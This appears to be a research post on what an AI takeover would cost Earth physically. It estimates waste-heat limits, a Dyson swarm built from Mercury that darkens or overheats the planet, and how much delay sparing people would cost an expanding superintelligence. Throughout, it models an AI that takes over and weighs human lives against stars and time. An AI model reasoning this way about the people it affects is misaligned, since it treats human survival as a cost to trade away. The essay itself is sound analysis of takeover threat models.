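An industry that used coal, oil or gas would warm Earth with carbon dioxide well before its waste heat mattered. Each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, as much as the waste heat from 100 times today's energy use. Hansen and colleagues expect 4.8 °C of warming from one doubling. An AI trying to grow quickly might burn fuel to power its first factories without capturing the carbon dioxide. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times more heat per kilogram than carbon dioxide, and factories that stopped checking for leaks could release a lot of them.

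Toxic waste is harder to estimate because it depends so much on the process. Mines leave acid and heavy metals, smelters give off sulphur dioxide, and chip factories use poisonous gases. Industry today limits this pollution mainly because laws require it. A thousand times as much industry without such laws could poison rivers and farmland across whole continents, though an AI would recover waste worth reusing and filter air that had to stay clean for its own chips.

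Loss of oxygen is a much smaller danger than people sometimes think. Freitas calculates that burning the whole biosphere would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. Burning all the coal he lists, including undiscovered deposits, would use at most 5%, which would affect breathing about as much as climbing 400 metres. Suffocating people would take either a deliberate effort or a vast process that consumed oxygen for thousands of years.

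Freitas also describes "gray dust," airborne machines that live on sunlight and air. They could become dense enough to block the light, which would starve plants.

### Ways to keep Earth cool enough

Damage caused by carelessness would take the fewest resources to prevent. Capturing carbon dioxide, sealing leaks and filtering smoke would use a few per cent of an industry's output, and perhaps much less with a superintelligence's engineering. The heat that industry gives off can't be filtered out, but an AI could reduce it by using less power on Earth or offset it by blocking some sunlight.

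A limit of 2 watts per square metre would allow 10¹⁵ watts, or 50 times today's energy use. That much heat would warm Earth by 0.6 to 2.4 °C, depending on feedbacks. This would add to the warming people have already caused and would be harmful, but most people could survive it. Industry on Earth would have to stop growing after between five and six doublings and expand elsewhere, so the limit would mainly delay growth.

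Shading Earth would allow more industrial growth. Cancelling 37 watts per square metre of heating means blocking about 15% of the sunlight, which takes a screen of at least 20 million square kilometres, somewhat larger than Russia. Made from film weighing 10 grams per square metre, the screen would weigh 200 million tonnes, a tenth of the world's annual steel production. Lifting it off Earth would, in theory, take as much energy as an industry a thousand times larger than today's uses in about ten minutes. Plants would lose 15% of their light and rainfall would change, so some harvests would shrink. Shading also stops being useful as power use grows, because at 10¹⁷ watts the screen would have to block four-fifths of the sunlight, leaving too little for crops.

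Even if the AI let Earth become too hot, it could keep people alive indoors. Growing food under lamps takes roughly 10,000 watts per person, because plants turn little of the light into food. For eight billion people that is 8 × 10¹³ watts, four times what humanity uses now but less than 1% of the 10¹⁶ watts that would be overheating the planet. Building the shelters in time would be harder than powering them, and the people inside would depend on the AI for everything.

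Moving industry into space would keep its heat off Earth. Balbi and Lingam see this as the way for a civilisation to keep growing without ruining its planet. Zhu and Zhu object that space is a poor place to lose heat, since there is no air or water to carry it away and large computers would need enormous radiators. Getting rid of 10¹⁶ watts at 60 °C would take about 7 million square kilometres of flat, two-sided radiator, a little less than the area of Australia, but the solar panels to supply that power would cover five times that area.

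Zhu and Zhu also point out that rocket launches heat Earth, so equipment sent into space has to run long enough to offset the heat from its launch. Factories on the Moon or Mercury would avoid most of those launches. Once those factories were working, an AI could keep expanding without warming Earth, provided its collectors didn't come between Earth and the Sun.

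## How collecting the Sun's output would darken Earth

Factories in space would run mostly on sunlight, and an AI that always sought more energy would keep adding solar collectors. A very large number of them would form a Dyson swarm, which orbits a star and captures much or all of its light. If the swarm orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does, it would block the light that people need to grow food.

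The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a 1960 paper about how astronomers might find advanced aliens. He reasoned that even 1% growth a year would multiply an industry a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, so a growing civilisation would soon want all the light of its star. He imagined spreading Jupiter's mass into a shell two or three metres thick, at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. The shell would be "a loose collection or swarm of objects" (quoted in Centauri Dreams), each on its own orbit, because he thought a solid one would be unstable.

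### Building a swarm from Mercury

The best-known construction schedule comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to show that a civilisation could easily launch probes to other galaxies, which takes a great deal of power. They chose Mercury as the source of material because it is close to the Sun and consists mostly of metal. Half of its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, gives

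0.5 × 3.30 × 10²³ kg ÷ 4.21 × 10²² m² ≈ 3.92 kg/m²,

which is a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Large mirrors would concentrate the sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, and these would beam power to wherever it was needed.

The schedule rests on five assumptions:

- Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power.
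- A tenth of that power throws material into space, and the rest goes on processing or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre receives about 9 billion watts. If one-thirtieth of that, or 0.3 billion watts, goes into lifting material off Mercury, at about 9 million joules per kilogram, the first panels could lift about 5 million tonnes in five years. That is enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors, which then power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

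Growing from one square kilometre to the whole sphere takes 55 doublings, so on this schedule the swarm would double about every eight months, a little faster than Binder's estimate for automated industry on Earth. At one doubling a year, the swarm would take 55 years. A superintelligence might also shorten the five-year processing time. A participant in one online discussion guessed that cutting it to six months would reduce the whole project to about three years. Binder's formula for growth with delays gives about six years, because gathering the energy to lift the material still takes time.

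An early objection was that the project would take too long to recover the energy it used. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports an estimate that recovering the energy used to dismantle Mercury would take 174 years. But the Sun emits that much energy in only 78 minutes, so taking 174 years to recover it would mean that the collectors were catching only about a millionth of the Sun's output.

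### Could Mercury stand the heat?

Waste heat is a more serious problem. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* notes that the power beamed to Mercury near the end would melt the launch equipment. If all the Sun's output went there and became heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away. The post assumes that lifting the planet produces as much heat as useful work. The table shows the shortest possible time to disassemble Mercury at several surface temperatures under that assumption.

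| Highest surface temperature | Time needed to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 K, near the melting point of rock and iron | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years |
| 4,000 K, near the highest melting point of any material | 50 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions would make this worse, since only a tenth of the power goes to lifting. Their 31-year schedule is therefore too short for the design they describe.

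Mirrors and lenses cannot use sunlight to heat something hotter than the Sun, because that would break the second law of thermodynamics. Another critic argued that concentrating so much power on Mercury would break the law in this way, but the limit doesn't apply to collectors that first turn light into electricity. These release most of the heat where they are and can send the electricity anywhere. The critic raised a stronger objection by asking how the machines on Mercury would avoid melting.

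Thinner collectors avoid most of the problem. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. The film alone would need a thousandth of Mercury's mass. At 2,000 K, a machine could lift that much in about a year and a half.

One of the two later wrote online that he had come to prefer foil so light that the pressure of sunlight holds it up against the Sun's gravity, which would require only the biggest asteroids. A reflecting foil can hover if it weighs less than about 1.5 grams per square metre. Covering the whole sphere would take 6 × 10¹⁹ kg, or less than 3% of the asteroid belt. The asteroids therefore hold enough material to block Earth's sunlight, although their abundance is usually given as a reason to expect that an AI would leave Earth alone.

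*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) favors Mars as the production site because its surface is easier to work on, but does not rule out Mercury. The paper says a collector at Mars's distance from the Sun would need 23 times the area of one at Mercury's to gather the same energy. At the planets' average distances, the ratio is closer to 15. For people on Earth, where the collectors orbit matters more than which planet supplied the metal.

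### The last few years of construction

An analysis posted on an online forum uses Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule to estimate when Earth would go dark. It finds that Earth would lose almost no sunlight through year 27 and a few per cent in year 28. Most of the light would disappear in the two or three years before year 31.

The pattern is right, but the dates are probably about five years too early. Year 31 is when the last material leaves Mercury, and it takes another five years to become collectors in their final orbits. Much less of the swarm is needed to finish the mining. At a third of a tenth efficiency, taking Mercury apart uses 30 times its binding energy in sunlight. Spread over the last four years of mining, that is

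30 × 1.8 × 10³⁰ J ÷ 1.3 × 10⁸ s ≈ 4 × 10²³ W,

or about a thousandth of the Sun's output. Earth's daylight would hardly have changed when Mercury disappeared. With a doubling every eight months, the collectors would cover 6% of the sphere in about year 33 and all of it in year 36.

Complete darkness would also require placing the collectors carefully. If they had the same total area as the sphere but were scattered at random, some would sit behind others and about 37% of the light would get through. Thinner collectors made from the same mass of metal could form several layers and block nearly all the light.

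### Would Earth freeze?

According to the same analysis, the surface would freeze within months and the oceans over centuries. This assumes that Earth loses the Sun's warmth as well as its light.

If Earth lost all sunlight, the air would at first cool by about 2 °C a day, and most land would be below freezing within weeks. The sea would cool more slowly because it has much more heat to lose. Cooling the top 100 metres to freezing point would take about a year, and cooling the whole ocean would take more than a decade. *Influencias astronómicas sobre la evolución geológica y biológica de la tierra* (2025) gives an ocean cooling time of about two and a half years for a different case, where dust from an impact blocks the Sun. Surface ice would insulate the water below and thicken only with the square root of time, so freezing the oceans to the bottom would take roughly 100,000 years.

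Much less dimming could eventually freeze the surface. Centauri Dreams' *Sunshade* (2023) explains that cutting sunlight by 1.5% lowers Earth's effective temperature by 1 °C. As ice spreads, it reflects more light and cools the planet further. Using a climate model, Voigt and Marotzke's *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth* (2009) found that ice would cover all the oceans if sunlight fell below a threshold between 91% and 94% of today's level. In a different model, *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (2026) found that 94% was low enough, but the change took about 1,300 years. People would have plenty of time to respond if a swarm stopped at 6% coverage, but one that kept doubling would cover the Sun completely less than three years after reaching that point.

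But a swarm would still release the energy it collects from the Sun. Dyson wrote that an enclosed star would radiate "as copiously" as before, only in the infrared. The astronomer Jason Wright makes the same point in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). A swarm has to give off all the energy it uses as waste heat, unless it sends some out of the system, for example as radio waves.

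In another online discussion, one participant assumed that the swarm would release only two-thirds of the energy as heat and guessed that Earth would average −60 °C. Another replied that a swarm used for computing releases all of the energy as heat.

A full shell at Mercury's distance would be about 360 °C, too cool to glow visibly, so it would emit infrared. If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive the same 1,361 watts per square metre that it gets from the Sun today. Earth would absorb more of that energy, because it reflects about 30% of sunlight but very little infrared. Averaged over Earth's surface, the energy absorbed would rise from 240 to as much as 340 watts per square metre.

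If the upper air absorbed all of this heat, the ground would average about 5 °C. If much of it reached the ground, Earth could become far hotter, since 340 watts is above most estimates of the limit for a runaway greenhouse. Only a detailed climate model could show which is more likely. Freezing is far from certain, but plants would die either way because they can't live on infrared light. People without stored food or artificial light to grow crops would starve within about a year.

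An AI might instead put its collectors outside Earth's orbit, where they would not block sunlight. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that this is the only place where ordinary solar cells would stay cool enough to work and life on Earth could continue. The collectors would still radiate heat inwards and warm Earth, by as much as 140 °C for some complete spheres, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters therefore considers a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of the sphere, according to pv magazine, and collect 4% of the Sun's output while warming Earth by less than 3 °C.

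That swarm needs 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, which by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures is more than the mass of all Mercury's rock. Getting it would mean mining a larger planet, possibly Earth. Wright's analysis favours small, hot swarms because adding mass to them brings very little benefit. An AI that wanted to use its material efficiently would therefore probably build inside Earth's orbit.

### The price of a gap

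The discussion *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* covers what might happen to Earth if a fairly "nice" AI left it alone but built a swarm from everything else. According to the author, such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to Earth using few resources. The usual estimate of what it would give up is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the share that Earth intercepts. A hole in the swarm that let through only this much would have to be about 4,900 km wide at Mercury's distance.

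The hole would not be enough, because the Sun is a disc 1.39 million km across rather than a point. Somebody on Earth would see only a tiny part of it through the hole, so the planet would receive about 1/30,000 of normal daylight, roughly 13 times as bright as full moonlight.

To show Earth the whole disc, the gap has to be as wide as the bundle of light between the Sun and Earth. Mercury's orbit is 0.387 of the way to Earth, so the radius of the gap is

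0.613 × 696,000 km + 0.387 × 6,400 km ≈ 429,000 km.

The opening that lets sunlight reach Earth would take up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere's area, about 30,000 times the usual figure for Earth's share of the Sun's output. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's fortune, the amount requested from Arnault would rise from $77 to about $2.3 million.

Earth would still absorb only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The rest of the light through the gap would pass Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it. That light would cover a patch about 4.4 million km wide, where each square metre of collector would gather only about a twenty-sixth as much power as one at Mercury's distance. An AI with collectors to spare might still put some there, which would bring the loss of light back towards the usual figure.

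Earth also moves, so the gap has to follow it. An alternative in the forum analysis is to leave a permanent ring empty, which by its estimate would give up 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output. This estimate also treats the Sun as a point. A ring that narrow would give Earth about 0.7% of normal daylight, and one wide enough to expose the Sun's whole disc would mean leaving out about 0.7% of the swarm.

Another problem with the ring is that ordinary satellites can't leave it empty. Every free orbit around the Sun lies in a flat plane through the Sun's centre, so each satellite must either stay in Earth's orbital plane or cross it twice per orbit. Hovering foils could leave the ring empty, because sunlight holds them in place.

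For orbiting collectors, a moving gap is more practical. The analysis suggests giving them thrusters so they can move out of Earth's sunlight. But a thin collector could instead turn edge-on for the five to seven hours it took to pass in front of Earth. The AI would have to maintain the gap for as long as the swarm existed. Project Dyson (2026) reports astronomer Brian Lacki's finding that collisions would destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years. The resulting debris would not leave a gap for Earth.

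### Mirrors and lamps

Lighting Earth with mirrors would use at least as much sunlight as leaving a gap in the collectors. A mirror at Mercury's distance from the Sun can focus sunlight towards Earth, but the image of the Sun it forms there is 2.2 million km wide, about 170 times the width of the planet, so nearly all the light misses.

Electric lamps avoid this problem because an AI can put them close to Earth. Lamps with 50% efficiency would need 3.5 × 10¹⁷ watts of electricity to replace all of Earth's sunlight. If a third of the collected sunlight became electricity, the lamps would use 3 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. That is more than the bare minimum but about 5,000 times less than the light lost through a gap at Mercury's distance. The AI would also have to build the lamps and the satellites that carry them.

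| What the AI provides | Share of the Sun's output given up | What Earth gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hole sized for a point Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | one 30,000th of daylight |
| Moving gap for the whole disc | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, less if outer collectors catch the rest | full daylight |
| Permanent ring sized for a point Sun | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% of daylight |
| Permanent ring for the whole disc | 0.7% | full daylight |
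| Lamps for the whole planet | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | full artificial daylight |
| Lamps for food crops indoors | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | food for eight billion people |

None of these figures includes protecting Earth from the swarm's heat. Without that protection, Earth would overheat even if the swarm had a gap to let sunlight through. If the rest of the swarm formed a full shell at Mercury's distance, Earth would receive its normal sunlight plus an equal amount of infrared from the shell. It would absorb up to 580 watts per square metre, about twice the usual limit for a runaway greenhouse. In his essay, Yudkowsky discusses leaving a hole so that Earth gets some sunlight "not transformed to infrared", but he doesn't count the infrared that would still come from the rest of the shell.

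To prevent this, the AI would have to stop the collectors from radiating towards Earth. At any moment, 31% of the shell would be visible from Earth. Those collectors could have reflective backs, which give off little heat, and separate radiators turned edge-on to Earth. This wouldn't use up much sunlight, but it would make the collectors heavier or less efficient, and the AI could lose more that way than by letting Earth keep its daylight. Earth would need the same protection if lamps reproduced full sunlight. If the swarm's heat kept Earth at a bearable temperature, weaker lamps that gave plants only the colours they use might be enough.

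### Dismantling the Sun

A superintelligence might eventually want the Sun's matter as well as its light, since the Sun weighs about 750 times as much as everything that orbits it. An online essay argues that an advanced AI would want this matter for computers and would probably turn at least half of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years.

A reader replied that lifting all that gas against the Sun's gravity would take about 20 million years of the Sun's output, although heat already inside the Sun would provide half the energy. That figure fits a Sun of uniform density. The real Sun is much denser in the middle, which raises the total to nearly 60 million years of output, or about 30 million after subtracting the heat.

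Taking the whole Sun apart in 10,000 years would therefore require about 3,000 times the power it now produces. Fusing some of the removed hydrogen could supply the energy, if the AI could build the reactors. But if even a tenth of that power escaped as waste heat, it would heat Earth as much as 300 Suns would. A slower project would produce less heat but take millions of years.

Removing even 1% of the Sun's mass could freeze Earth. The brightness of a star like the Sun varies roughly as the fourth power of its mass, so the Sun would be about 4% dimmer once it had adjusted to the loss. If the AI took the material beyond Earth's orbit, the Sun's weaker pull would also let Earth drift 1% farther out, reducing its sunlight by another 2%. Earth would then receive about 94% of its current sunlight, the level at which it froze over in the 2026 climate model.

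One commenter suggested taking only 0.1% of the Sun's mass. That would reduce Earth's sunlight by about 0.6% and cool it by less than half a degree before climate feedbacks, while giving the AI more than 300 times Earth's mass. Another commenter thought that an AI able to dismantle the Sun could light Earth artificially, so that people would hardly notice the difference. Fusion-powered lamps would need only about a billionth of the Sun's present output. But a swarm might take decades to build, while dismantling the Sun might take thousands of years or more, so people would first have to survive the swarm.

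## How much time sparing Earth would cost, and what that time is worth

An AI that could spread to other galaxies would lose almost nothing by giving up the Sun. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that light sent from Earth now could reach galaxies containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If the AI left the solar system to people forever, it would lose at most one part in 10²¹ of what it could own. It would lose far more by starting late, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Using Ord's lower figure, the loss would be about 6,000 stars for every second the AI waited.

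Greenblatt therefore thinks, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that an AI that kept people alive would probably lose mainly time. Leaving people the sunlight and rock they use would be a very small loss by comparison.

### Published guesses about the delay

Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable, while industry grew as fast as that allowed, would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He put the delay at hours or days if the views of Yudkowsky's institute are right, though he finds those views implausible. The two guesses differ because they assume different rates of growth. An AI that builds faster loses less time by building somewhere else, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to have nanotechnology within days should expect sparing Earth to delay it less.

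Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping people alive is easier than the task Christiano considers, because they could survive in shelters while industry ruined everything outside.

In the discussion about boiling the oceans, a participant's central guess was that an AI would gain several days by using Earth that intensively. The participant thought a few months was plausible and several years was the maximum. The guess assumes a civilisation with mature technology, and the participant said the answer depended on how quickly that civilisation could build industry in space.

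None of these guesses rests on a detailed model. Greenblatt calls his own notes "low-effort", and Christiano wrote that the exact delay was complicated to work out. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, explains why better estimates are hard to find. Many people have studied how capable AIs might become, but almost nobody has worked out how long those AIs would need to build a particular thing, such as a Dyson swarm. Epoch AI suggests defining the technology precisely, stating how many AIs there are and how fast they work, and then estimating the time. It knew of only one person who had done this publicly, Binder, who designed the solar power system that doubles in weeks. His design is for Earth, so it doesn't give the delay by itself, which is the difference between growth on Earth and growth in space.

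### Ten doublings on Earth or in space

A rough formula shows why the guesses vary so much. Suppose an AI needs a certain number of doublings before it can send probes to other galaxies, and that sparing Earth forces it to make *N* of them in space instead of here. Then

delay ≈ N × (T_space − T_Earth),

where the two *T*s are the doubling times in each place.

Ten is a reasonable but probably high value for *N*. A limit of 10¹⁵ watts on Earth would keep the warming survivable for most people. An AI that ignored people might continue to 10¹⁸ watts, a thousand times as much. If it stopped at 10¹⁷ watts to keep its own equipment cool, *N* would be about seven.

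The table applies the formula to ten doublings. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how much slower industry would be in space.

| Doubling time on Earth | Delay if doublings take 10% longer in space | 50% longer | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 week | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| One month | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months |
| One year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |

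By the same formula, a total delay of one month means that each of the ten doublings takes only three days longer in space than on Earth. If industry on Earth doubles every week, factories in space could take 40% longer to double and the delay would still be about a month. If it doubles every year, they would have to keep within 1% of the speed on Earth, which would be a strange coincidence given how different the two places are. Guessing a delay of about a month therefore means assuming that industry will be doubling every few weeks or months by the time it becomes dangerous to people.

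That assumption could be right. Suppose again that the doubling time starts at a year and halves with every three doublings. By the time industry reached 10¹⁵ watts, it would be doubling in about 100 days, and the next ten doublings would take just over 14 months. The delay would be seven months if each of those doublings took 50% longer in space, and six weeks if each took 10% longer.

Growth could also be faster in space than on Earth. Solar panels produce more power there, especially near Mercury, where sunlight is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth. If growth is faster in space, the formula gives a negative number, so an AI would move its growth there early for its own benefit. It might still run factories on Earth, but they would soon be a small part of the total, and closing them would cause little delay.

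### How quickly a swarm could double

In *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, the forum user kokotajlod calculated that an AI could take Mercury apart in about four years if its industry there doubled every month. The calculation starts with a colony of a million tonnes, which would have to grow about 10¹⁴-fold, or double 47 times. It leaves out the heat that would build up on Mercury, as kokotajlod acknowledged.

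Someone replied that the five years Armstrong and Sandberg allow for turning rock into working collectors is in effect their doubling time, and that machines built by advanced AI might need only days or weeks. The first claim is mistaken, because the swarm in their schedule doubles about every eight months. If it doubled only every five years, it would take 275 years to finish. But the reply is right that the construction time is very important. Putting shorter times into Binder's formula for growth with delays gives these results:

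| Time to turn rock into collectors | Doubling time of the swarm |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 1 week |

The last row probably needs technology that nobody has designed yet. The person who proposed the shorter times also thought a scarce material could limit the pace, such as an ingredient of the onboard computers or the argon that some thrusters use. Another participant compared today's plans for mining and manufacturing in space to a medieval blacksmith next to a modern battery factory.

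The delay therefore varies widely with the engineering estimates used. If solar power on Earth doubles every 16 days, as in Binder's fastest design, and a swarm doubles every eight months, ten doublings take over six years longer in space than on Earth. If collectors take two weeks to build, the swarm grows faster than Binder's panels, and there is no delay from slower doublings. The six-year figure compares an optimistic design for Earth with a cautious one for space, so it is probably too high for a superintelligence that is equally good at both.

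### Starting industry in space

The formula leaves out the time needed to set up the first factories in space. An AI that doesn't care about Earth can keep growing here while its ships travel and its first machines start work, but one that respects a limit on its growth here may have to wait for them.

How long the AI waits depends on how early it sends the ships. At one doubling a year, industry would take more than five years to reach 10¹⁵ watts, plenty of time to get to Mercury and begin mining. At one doubling a week, industry would get there in less than six weeks, while the most fuel-efficient trip to Mercury takes three and a half months. Even if the ships left on the first day, they would still be travelling two months after growth on Earth had to stop. For an AI growing that fast, the journey could cause a longer delay than slower factories would. It could avoid most of the wait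 by starting on the Moon, which is three days away.

The size of the first shipment also affects the delay. At its 2026 rate, SpaceX would take about 500 years to launch a million tonnes. It could launch a thousand tonnes in six months, but the colony would then need ten more doublings to reach the size that kokotajlod assumed, which would add ten months at one doubling a month. So the AI would want a much larger launch industry than today's before it limited growth on Earth, and 50 times today's energy use would probably be enough to support one.

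### What a month costs in galaxies

Light that left Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Galaxies beyond that distance are receding too fast for it ever to catch them. Ord calls everything within the limit the affectable universe, and it is the largest possible version of the reachable universe, the region that probes could still get to. Light that leaves a year later gets about one light-year less far. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost in a year is

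3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. He puts the number of galaxies in the region at about 20 billion, so roughly three slip out of reach every year.

In a month of delay, the AI would lose on average a twelfth of that, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups and clusters, and each one goes out of reach as a unit, so the AI might lose nothing in a particular month, or a thousand galaxies at once.

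With probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, an AI could reach only a thousandth as much matter. But Ord finds that the share lost for each year of delay is nearly the same at any speed above 2% of light speed. An AI would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1% of the region it could reach, and a billion years to lose about 20%.

He points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. A third of that increase would be enough, since the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. An AI could improve its probes whether or not it spared Earth, so the delay would still reduce the volume it could reach. But a tiny error in the design of the probes could reduce that volume by more than a month's delay to keep people alive would.

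These figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as most cosmologists expect. Ord warns of some evidence against the standard model. If the expansion stopped accelerating, his limits might not apply.

### Sunlight lost while waiting

If an AI never left the solar system, delay would lose it sunlight instead of galaxies. By the usual estimate, the Sun will keep shining much as it does now for about another five billion years, so a year's delay would waste one part in five billion of the remaining light. An AI that set out for other galaxies a year late would lose almost the same share. A month's delay would lose about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in either case.

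Even that may be too high. According to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. If an AI could eventually use the Sun's material this way, a year of ordinary sunlight would be about one part in 850 billion of the energy available to it. Nobody knows how to build such a power source, but Ord argues that if any method of this kind works, the starlight lost while waiting becomes insignificant.

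Some goals would give an AI a reason to wait. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the background temperature will be a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could in theory do a trillion times as much computing. He treats this as an upper limit, because hardware may never work at such temperatures, and other researchers have questioned the idea. But if it is even partly right, an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible should collect its resources early and use most of them very late. It would still lose galaxies by setting out later, but a month without extra computing now would hardly matter.

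### The same delay counted in lives or stars

A very small share of the universe is still a huge amount. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it has 10¹³ stars. Advanced computers around each star might carry out 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a person might take 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at a time. If each lived for a century, a one-second delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. A more cautious estimate, with ten billion biological people around each star, still gives more than 10¹³ lives lost per second.

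On the cautious estimate, a month's delay means that roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ fewer people will ever live, which is ten billion times the present population. An AI that only wanted to create as many happy people as possible might therefore conclude that everyone alive today was an obstacle.

Bostrom, however, argued that people who want to create as much good as possible should care more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades matters far less than the risk of never settling them at all. He calculated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, if rushing its expansion raised a patient AI's risk of failure by even one part in five billion, the AI would lose as much as it would from a year's delay.

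*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) argues that only the relative loss from delay matters, so there is no need for a desperate rush. This works well when the value of everything being compared grows with the size of the universe, as it does for faster probes and safer launches, which improve the outcome in every galaxy. It may not work for keeping eight billion people alive, since an AI could value them at a fixed amount however much else it owned.

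A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* described an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points from every star it uses. The reader thought it would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone. But killing all eight billion people would lose it only as many points as it gains from eight million stars, and by Ord's lower count, a delay of about 20 minutes would lose it that many stars. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at about 2,000 points, or two stars. The tiny share of stars lost to a delay is reassuring only if the AI's concern for people grows with its wealth, or if it has so much that another billion stars hardly matter to it.

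### An impatient AI

Everything changes if the AI would rather have resources sooner. Economists describe this preference with a discount rate. At a rate of 1% a year, something that arrives next year is worth about 1% less than the same thing today, and the loss compounds. If the AI's whole expansion starts *t* years late, its value falls by

1 − 1.01^(−t).

For one month, *t* is 1/12 and the loss is 0.00083, nearly one part in a thousand. The next table compares this with the loss to an AI that has no preference about timing and cares only about how many galaxies it can reach.

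| Delay | Share lost by a patient AI | Share lost at a 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% |
| Ten years | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 9% |

The impatient AI loses about 50 million times as much from the same short delay, even though its 1% discount rate is lower than the 2 to 4% governments often use when deciding whether to build a road or a dam. Nobody knows what rate a superintelligence would have, or whether it would discount the future. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting for moral goods, and a machine whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to discount either.

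Greenblatt accepts that impatience could outweigh an AI's very small wish to keep people alive. He suggests this happens if a month's delay reduces the value of what the AI gets by much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of about 0.001% a year is enough to reach one part in a million, so an AI could be far more patient than any government and still lose that much by waiting.

Impatience also makes nearby resources more important. If an AI discounts the future at 1% a year, a star system that takes 1,000 years to reach is worth about a twenty-thousandth of one available today. The Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would be worth practically nothing. The AI would care mainly about what it could use in the next few centuries. Much of that is in the solar system, where Earth has nearly half of the rock, metal and ice outside the giant planets. An impatient AI would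 therefore lose more than a patient one by leaving Earth alone, as well as by waiting.

Greenblatt offers the reassurance that an impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover, especially a slow one, and is more likely to accept a deal with people instead. This helps most when the discount rate is very high. At 50% a year, a takeover that took five years would lose most of its value. At 1% it would lose only about 5%, which would hardly discourage an AI, yet a month spent on sparing people would still lose that AI millions of times more value than it would lose a patient one.

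An AI could behave like this without being impatient in the ordinary sense. If it believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by some disaster before it had spread to other stars, each month of waiting would reduce the value it could expect by about as much as a 1% annual discount rate would. Rivals can have the same effect, since an AI that falls behind may lose its share to someone else.

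### Shelters and uploaded minds

The delay also depends on what the AI tries to save. Greenblatt describes three options. Preserving Earth, which means avoiding catastrophic damage to the environment, would delay the AI the most. Letting the oceans boil but keeping people alive in shelters would delay it less. Scanning people's brains and running them on computers as uploaded minds would delay it the least.

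He thinks preserving Earth would probably require less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and that uploading everyone might require about a trillionth or even less. He gives no calculation for either figure. At Ord's rate of loss, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five years and a trillionth to less than two days. Five years would cover most of the delays in the table of ten doublings, but it would be too short if industry takes a year to double on Earth and much more than 50% longer in space.

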